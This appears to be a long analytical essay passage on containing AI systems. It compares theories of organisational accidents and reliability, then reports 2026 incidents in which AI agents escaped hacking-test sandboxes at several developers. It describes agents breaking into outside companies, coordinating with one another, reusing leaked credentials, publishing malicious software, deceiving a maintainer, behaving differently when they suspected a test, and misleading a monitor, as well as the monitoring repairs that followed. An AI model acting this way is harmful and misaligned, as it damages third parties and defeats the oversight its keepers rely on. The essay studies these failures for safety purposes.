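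Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, explained how people can cause a disaster while following their own rules. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she traced how NASA and its contractor came to accept damage to the Shuttle's booster seals without reckless managers breaking the rules. Engineers studied each case of damage, found a reason to think it tolerable and recorded it through the proper procedure. The next case then looked normal if it was only a little worse. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It is hard to detect from inside the organisation because the paperwork shows people being careful at every step.

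An AI's keepers could do the same with odd behaviour in tests. If the first model to probe the edge of its sandbox does no harm, they may write down an explanation and carry on. By the time a tenth model does it, they may consider probing normal.

### Sagan's test on nuclear forces

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly secret archives of US nuclear forces. Nuclear weapons looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory, because the forces had plenty of money, strict discipline and backup systems for almost everything, and there had been no accidental nuclear explosion. The high-reliability theory predicted that the files would show backups catching errors and commanders learning from them, while Perrow's predicted small faults combining in strange ways and backups causing new problems.

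Sagan found many close calls, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One night a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the connected alarm was wired wrongly and gave the signal for pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile coming from Cuba. Someone had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack just as a satellite appeared over the horizon.

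He also examined the bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968. It was there to watch a missile-warning station in case the station's own links failed. If its bombs had exploded near the station, commanders might have concluded that a Soviet attack had begun, so the extra safeguard had created a new way to start a war by mistake.

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. In a summary of the research, *Limits of safety*, he gives three reasons. Adding safety devices to a complex organisation often creates hidden common-cause failures. Tight coupling means that when one system fails, others quickly follow. And people inside the organisation have their own interests, which limit what it learns from accidents. For example, a unit may be punished for reporting a near miss, which gives it a reason to keep quiet.

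La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had made a straw man of his group's position. The group had described how some organisations achieve remarkable safety, he said, but had never promised that it would last or that every organisation could achieve it. This reply is fair, but it weakens much of the optimistic case for boxing, because if high reliability is uncommon, it is hard to count on every AI developer to reach it.

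The test is also hard to interpret because there was no accidental nuclear explosion, so both theories can fit the same files. An optimist can say that the officer on the runway was part of a safety system that worked, while a pessimist can say that only luck put him there in time. But the files show that people at the top believed the system was safer than it was.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both sides. They argue that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Air traffic control, for instance, is safe partly because its designers keep aircraft far apart, which makes the system loosely coupled. They also distinguish reliability from safety. The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in 1999 because its software mistook the jolt of its legs unfolding for a landing and shut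 off the engines, even though the sensors and software both did what their specifications required.

They think Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers can make a system safe by removing the hazard, not only by adding backups. Understanding Society's *System safety* (2018) gives the example of a nuclear plant that stores radioactive solutions in containers shaped to keep them too far apart to start a chain reaction, even if an operator is careless. Sagan himself later recommended something similar in *On the Brink*, a review of Schlosser's book. He wrote that accidents will happen, and that no sensible goal requires keeping more than a thousand nuclear weapons ready for immediate launch.

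For AI, this favours barriers that don't depend on anyone staying alert, such as a computer with no network hardware, over adding more alarms.

### AI developers in 2026

Both sides' examples suggest that institutions have achieved high reliability under rather particular conditions:

- The technology is stable enough for people to master it. Airliners change slowly, and the pressure of the sea does not change at all.
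- Errors are affordable, so that people can learn from them. *Thresher* was a tragedy, but the Navy had other submarines.
- Feedback comes quickly. A pilot who lands badly knows at once.
- Outsiders with real power check the work, as aviation authorities do.
- Reliability comes before output. The carrier stops flying until somebody finds the tool.

AI developers are furthest from the first condition. METR, an AI-evaluation non-profit, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's relevant abilities and inclinations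 might change suddenly with scale. A team that has mastered one model may have to start again with the next, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's major releases came seven weeks apart.

For now, developers are well placed to recover from containment errors. The AIs that got out of their sandboxes in 2026 did limited damage, and the companies changed their practices afterwards. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that gave models Internet access and began to monitor the remaining web-search tests in real time. We would expect this kind of learning if the case for careful institutions is right, but it can continue only while escaped AIs are too weak to do irreversible harm.

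Feedback has been slow. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't discover a January 2026 incident until August, because its first search had missed some of the records. A company may have replaced the model by then. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which was too many for its staff to read, so it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Unlike an aircraft carrier's crew, it depended on the kind of system it was investigating to find out what had gone wrong.

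#### Who checks the developers

Outside scrutiny grew during 2026, but mostly by invitation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research.

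In October METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, meaning AIs that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

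If the models are safe because they are weak, that reassurance weakens as they grow more capable and does not extend to transhuman AI. The review does show an outsider publicly telling Anthropic something unwelcome, and Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact the review. However, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report, without wider access to its data or staff.

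METR had much more access for its November study, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but nobody else can check the findings without them. METR again agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models.

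Unlike METR, which can embarrass a company but can't stop it, an aviation authority can ground an aircraft. That power didn't prevent two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people within five months in 2018 and 2019, after the US regulator had left much of the certification to Boeing's own staff. But regulators around the world grounded every 737 MAX within days of the second crash.

#### Safety before output

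Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run is the clearest case of a developer giving up some output. On November 30, 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the industry had reached a stretch where it needed to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". The company delayed the run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun to require tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models.

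Amodei said that no particular incident lay behind the delay, and that it would last longer if the safety work was not good enough by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Weick and Sutcliffe would recommend acting before an accident, as Anthropic did, whereas NASA stopped flying only after it had lost a crew.

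Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises Anthropic's delay because nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one, and the company alone decides when the work is good enough. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing to investors, and it still released its new products on time. The post does accept that Anthropic probably delayed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

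Sam Altman said that the breach of Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training too, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So neither company always puts output first. But these pauses depended on what a chief executive thought at the time, not on rules like those that require a carrier to stop for a missing tool. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's 2026 safety policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it whenever it likes. Amodei defends the flexibility as necessary.

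Some of the people best placed to judge whether the AI companies are careful enough have left them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged the current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that the companies were not nearly careful enough and that new rules would not be sufficient without a change of culture. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and does slow down when necessary.

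Amodei replied to a different critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing safety decisions that had been expensive for Anthropic. These included withholding its Mythos models from general release between February and June, and adopting biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them. He also admitted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

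Resignations are ambiguous evidence about whether an institution is careful enough, because people who leave may be more worried than those who stay, and every large company has unhappy employees. But a high-reliability organisation depends on worried people speaking up while they still work there. If they believe that resigning is the only way to be heard, the organisation loses the staff most likely to report a problem such as a missing tool.

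### One careful company among many

If Anthropic or any other developer met all five conditions, its own box would be better, but the least careful builder would still account for most of the total risk. Amodei answers that a careful company changes the others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he reports that after a few such conversations the other companies become much more interested in it. Good practice has spread between institutions before. Orzalli, a retired admiral who oversaw SUBSAFE, notes that investigators used the programme as a benchmark after both Shuttle losses.

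Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that the trade is worth it, because he thinks even Anthropic's standard is far too low. The table shows how much depends on the effect on other developers. It covers ten hypothetical developers, each with an independent 2% chance per year that a box fails. The numbers are illustrative.

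| Situation | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
|---|---|
| All ten at 2% | 18.3% |
| One improves to 0.1%, nine stay at 2% | 16.7% |
| One improves to 0.1%, and its example brings the other nine down to 1% | 8.7% |
| One improves to 0.1%, but its lead makes the other nine hurry, at 2.5% | 20.5% |
| A licence brings all ten down to 0.5% | 4.9% |
| A licence brings nine down to 0.5%, and one evades it at 2% | 6.3% |

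An excellent developer hardly matters if it doesn't influence other developers, and however good its own box is, it makes things worse if it frightens competitors into cutting corners.

Licensing would directly constrain careless institutions. It would also help with the prisoner's dilemma Axios describes, in which each company would accept a slowdown if the others did but fears slowing down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories joined and could prove that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

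Amodei's proposed legislation would supply several of the missing conditions. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the authorities could block training or use. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, which would give people time to study it. This would slow the technology's development and speed up feedback, though 90 days is very short compared with the decades the Navy has had with submarines.

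Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would reduce N, the number of systems, rather than p. It too would need inspectors, to find builders who ignored it.

Inspection would also produce records that nobody has now. If every developer had to report every escape and near miss to the same office, all of them could learn from one company's mistake within days. Aviation has worked this way for decades. Pilots can report their own errors in confidence, and investigators publish what they find. Under-reporting by the laboratories suggests that the office would have to protect people who report incidents and would need a way to find the incidents that go unreported.

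Aviation regulators also have leverage over careless airlines because airlines want to fly to other countries. The European Union publishes a list of airlines that may not fly there, which gives governments elsewhere a reason to improve their inspections. The closest equivalent for AI developers is their need for advanced chips. These come from a few manufacturers, so regulators could require a licence to buy or rent them. That would cover most companies able to train a frontier model today. It would be less effective against a government that makes its own chips, and it would have no effect on model weights that someone already has.

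## The AI systems that got out in 2026

During 2026, AIs from several leading developers broke into other organisations' computers during testing. Most of the known cases happened in tests of hacking ability. In a typical test, an AI has to break into a target machine inside a sandbox and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Testers switch off many of the commercial version's safeguards to find out the most the model can do, so the sandbox has to contain an AI that has been told to break into computers.

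None of these AIs was transhuman. Some found flaws that the software's makers had missed, but they also crashed a service they depended on, mistook strangers' websites for their targets, and set off alarms.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

In the most serious case, OpenAI's models ended up inside Hugging Face's systems. An OpenAI technical report gives the date of each step, so we can see what the company's staff knew when they let the tests continue.

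The sandboxes had no direct Internet connection. But the AIs needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it through an internal service that was connected. Many training and test runs shared this service. In May, some agents (copies of a model working on their own with software tools) couldn't find files they needed and began leaving notes for one another on the service. On May 26, agents used a flaw in the service to reach the Internet. An OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden Internet access around the same time, but the leaders who handled the incident in July did not know about the notes, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

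On June 26, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic crashed the service late on July 4. Responders discovered the takeover on July 5. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' login details, blocked the routes they knew about, and rebuilt the service. They also reported the flaw to the supplier. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

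By July 8, agents were on the Internet again. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and found login details that its users had accidentally exposed. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then announced it on July 16, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

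OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, when agents were attacking its research network. Staff connected the two cases on July 20, and OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

OpenAI therefore had three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. Each time, somebody at the company had seen agents doing things that the sandbox was supposed to prevent. An aircraft carrier stops flight operations when a tool goes missing, but OpenAI kept the test running after an alert about its own network. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

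The July 5 repair dealt with the flaw but not with the agents' reasons for exploiting it. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. When the tests resumed, agents faced the same apparently impossible tasks with a rebuilt version of the same service. The research model behind most of the attack had also trained while the message board and Internet access existed. Rebuilding the service wiped the old notes, but the model could still have learned to look for such a channel.

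The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Many already had the right flag but had read online that the test also checked how they found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

### How OpenAI regained control

The monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 on July 19, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of research computers. Agents running a different model had regained control of the software service by using files that earlier agents had left there. Gruetzemacher had warned that dormant copies of an AI could restart an incident, but in this case leftover files were enough to restart it.

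Still, the agents never completed the first step from escape to takeover, which is to keep running without their keepers' help. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, so staff could stop them by ending the test and shutting them down. Even then, it took until July 29 to find and shut down one last saved version from the main model's family. A model that had copied itself to other people's computers would have been much harder to find.

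Hugging Face's defence is an encouraging sign that defenders can recover from an escape. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents had begun reconstructing the attack with open-source models before OpenAI contacted them. Defenders with weaker safeguards might not have noticed the attack.

The agents' cooperation is more worrying. Agents working on separate tasks shared login details and divided up the work, though nobody had asked them to help each other. One hesitated because attacking Hugging Face seemed to go beyond its instructions, then continued after another agent wrote "GO". Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. This gives some support to Karnofsky's fear that AIs would side with one another against people, although these agents were pursuing test answers and did not all agree.

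### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the Internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Four of the six runs hit the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. It stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day the review began, and published the cases a week later. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

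The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light in August while Anthropic was gathering records for METR's outside review. The wider search of about 481 million transcripts that followed found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic. They were:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up. The command for ending the task didn't work, and seven more attempts to give up also failed. It went on to break into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.
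- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down. It searched nearby addresses and broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped when it recognised the company as real.
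- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers download from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all of them security scanners, and one leaked login details that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. The library removed the software within an hour.

Mythos 5 also tried and failed to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account. Getting money is part of the second link in the chain. The models were trying to finish the exercise, and nothing in these cases suggests that they were trying to survive or spread.

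All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, Irregular. According to its instructions, Claude had no Internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. OpenAI (2026) reports that a mistake in Irregular's test environment also let an OpenAI model reach the Internet and break into a real website whose name matched that of its fictional target. This was a common-cause failure across competing companies, like the one in which a supplier sent pandemic influenza to thousands of laboratories, and better security inside Anthropic or OpenAI would not have prevented it.

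### An open path and a broken barrier

OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting flaws that neither its staff nor the software's supplier knew about. Claude got out through a connection that people had left open by mistake. Both count as escapes, but they have different implications for p, the chance that a box fails.

When an AI gets out by breaking a barrier, p depends heavily on its ability. A weaker model might never have found the flaws in OpenAI's software service, and a stronger one might find several in an afternoon, so a sandbox that holds this year's model may not hold next year's. Even a weak AI can use a path that is already open. How often such paths exist depends on the keepers, who can check the connections before every test. A more capable AI can still do more once it is outside.

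OpenAI's sandbox was also weak by design. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, pointed out in Gold's *What went wrong* that it was not completely cut off from the network. The agents left through the service that OpenAI had provided to make the sandbox useful. Lampson's difficulty applies here because a keeper who lets a program call a trusted service must also secure everything the service can do.

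### Tests with the Internet left on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models in late July. AISI gave the models Internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. No barrier failed, so in the terms used for boxing this was closer to a release than an escape, but the models went well beyond what AISI had meant to allow.

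Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the worst sequence, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, then invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Mythos 5 also left login details where other agents could find them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which took the other two actions, used login details that Mythos 5 had left. AIs from competing companies can evidently use each other's work without any arrangement between the companies.

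AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting harm, but admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and only because somebody was vigilant. It had considered open Internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the developers and testers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

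Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks unsurprising, given open Internet access and no filters. Those conditions made the attacks easier, but AISI found no such actions in 44 runs of the other five models under the same general conditions. So the model seems to have mattered as well as the setting, though 44 runs across five models is a small sample.

Meta and Google had cases too. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reports Meta's, which the AI Incident Database describes as an attack on a security flaw in a real outside service. The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026) reports that Google's model entered three companies' systems. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the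 Chinese developer Moonshot AI has also disclosed undesired behaviour by its agents. Nobody can calculate these companies' failure rates without knowing how many tests they ran.

### How often Claude got out

Six affected runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. By the formula for repeated trials, 100,000 more runs under the same conditions would have a 99% chance of including at least one. But the answer changes enormously with the way of counting:

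| What counts as a trial and a failure | Rate | Chance of at least one in 100,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| 6 affected runs in 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,500 | 99% |
| 3 incidents in the same test runs | 1 in 47,000 | 88% |
| 7 affected runs in 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million | 0.15% |

All six runs depended on mistakes in one partner's test environment, and four were repeats of a single exercise, so they shouldn't be treated as independent accidents, as they are in the first row. While the mistake remained, anyone repeating that exercise had a far higher chance of another incident than the average of 1 in 23,500. After Irregular closed the connection, the chance of an incident from that cause should have fallen below the average, close to zero.

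The last row has the opposite problem. Most of the 481 million transcripts came from other kinds of work, and many of those AIs may never have had a hard hacking task and a way to reach the Internet at the same time. Including them makes the rate look tiny but doesn't show that any particular sandbox was safe.

The rate depends heavily on the test conditions. AISI found 10 affected runs out of 122, or about 8%, which is roughly 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's first search. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that tested Mythos 5, a rate of 21% for that model. A single estimate of p that combined all these tests would depend mainly on how many easy tests it included.

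The number of incidents is also uncertain. Anthropic's first search missed an incident even though its staff were looking for that kind of failure. AISI has gone back through about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Developers that have not searched their records may have had incidents nobody knows about, so the number of disclosed cases is a minimum.

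### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic thought its first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told Claude that there was no Internet access, and Claude's written reasoning often described the real Internet as part of a simulation. On this account, Claude attacked real companies because of an arguably reasonable mistake. Anthropic was also cautiously optimistic because the newest model involved had stopped when it recognised that a target was real.

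In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs from the incident, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let it continue, and that it had been reckless about possible harm. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

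Later replays also weakened the hopeful example. When researchers replayed the internal model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

If a false instruction and an open connection were the whole problem, careful setup would solve it. If the AI also tends to explain away signs that it should stop, it may exploit the next mistake too. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. That could be true even if the AI has this tendency, because isolation can contain an AI with bad judgement as long as its operators close every way out.

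Anthropic found no single cause for the bias, but it did find that one decision had probably made it worse in Mythos 5. The company had trained two versions of the model, one of them on tasks that rewarded only accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping. It trained the other without those tasks and also taught it to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and its scores on alignment tests were only slightly worse, so Anthropic chose it. The company now believes that leaving out the tasks was a mistake.

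This looks like a mild form of the pressure to release an AI that people want to use. The people involved chose a more convenient model when the safety evidence was ambiguous.

### Running the tests again

Researchers can repeat an AI's escape, unlike Janet Parker's infection. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that models could solve only by leaving the permitted area, and counted how often each model took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving someone or breaking into another organisation. In a second set of tests, on ordinary programming work, it counted attempts to escape a simulated sandbox.

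| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was much worse than the others in the hacking exercise. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but they still did serious harm in nearly a third of runs, more often than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better in the sandbox tests. So p for these models did not simply rise with ability or fall with experience, and it depends on which behaviour one measures.

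The absolute rates probably overstate how often bad behaviour happens in ordinary use, because the AI that ran the simulations was trying to provoke it. Nobody knows how often customers give Claude an impossible task with unclear boundaries. Comparisons between models are more trustworthy, though the ranking depends somewhat on how the researchers built the test.

Anthropic also tested its models on a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight production models carried it out. Researchers had deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks it could cheat at, and that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that rewarding an AI for cheating during training can lead to much worse behaviour elsewhere, and that developers can reduce the danger before they put the AI in a box.

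#### What would have stopped Mythos 5

Researchers replayed parts of the original incident with small changes. Stronger hints that the Internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention the possibility, but did not significantly change its actions. Telling it directly that its target was live on the public Internet stopped it from publishing the malicious software by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

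A reminder of which systems it was allowed to access stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A rule given at the start of a task of hundreds of steps may therefore be a weak safeguard.

AISI later replayed its own incident, with more discouraging results. Its researchers edited the summary of events given to Mythos 5 to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express reports that the attack rate did not fall. When asked separately, the model often agreed that the attack would be harmful. AISI's replays used a different incident and method from Anthropic's, so they don't directly contradict Anthropic's result, but they show that telling an AI the truth about its situation doesn't reliably stop it.

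Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

#### When the AI suspects a test

An AI that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested will look safer than it is, and Anthropic warns that more capable models may do this. Mythos 5 already gave different answers depending on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise.

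A good score alone can't rule out that a model often misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 3 of 100 test runs, for a score of 3%. If it suspected a test in 95 of the 100 runs, and all three violations were in the other five, it misbehaved in 60% of the runs where it didn't suspect a test.

An AI that suspects it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. They might have been more careful with a real company. But Mythos 5 attacked real companies while calling them simulated, so an AI's belief that nothing is real is not a good reason to ignore what it does. Since suspicion can make a test score too high or too low, keepers can't correct the score just by adding a safety margin.

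### The repairs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and added a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers now have to agree to similar practices. They should check the sandbox before each test, make sure the task can be solved, and tell the AI which systems it may touch. Anthropic also recommends giving the AI an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access, which may be false.

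OpenAI's changes are similar. It added separate layers of network isolation and extended monitoring to training and testing, and it is building tools to stop every copy of a test at once. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, was still on hold in late August. Under its new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, staff would have paused the July 19 activity well before agents took control of the research cluster, but only if someone had recognised the alert as severe.

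AISI is building monitors that can block actions during a test, and now requires a reason for giving an AI Internet access.

These are the kinds of changes we would expect if careful institutions could keep AI systems contained, and one company's disclosure helped another find its own failures. But the developers designed many of these changes after studying the attacks they needed to catch. OpenAI estimates that its improved monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack in time, but it used that incident to improve the monitoring, and the next escape may look different.

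One of Anthropic's existing monitors also failed. It reviewed records after the event and would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. It flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see that reasoning, and about half when researchers hid it. Mythos 5 had in effect persuaded a gatekeeper, apparently without trying to. Anthropic's new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably in tests, and the company is working to make the older one harder to mislead.

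Ji suggested a more drastic precaution for risky tests, having engineers connect to the machines directly at the data centre instead of through the cloud. OpenAI has barred its high-risk tests from direct and indirect Internet access, but some can still use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. The AIs need this service for certain tasks, so its security now matters as much as the security of the service they escaped through in July.
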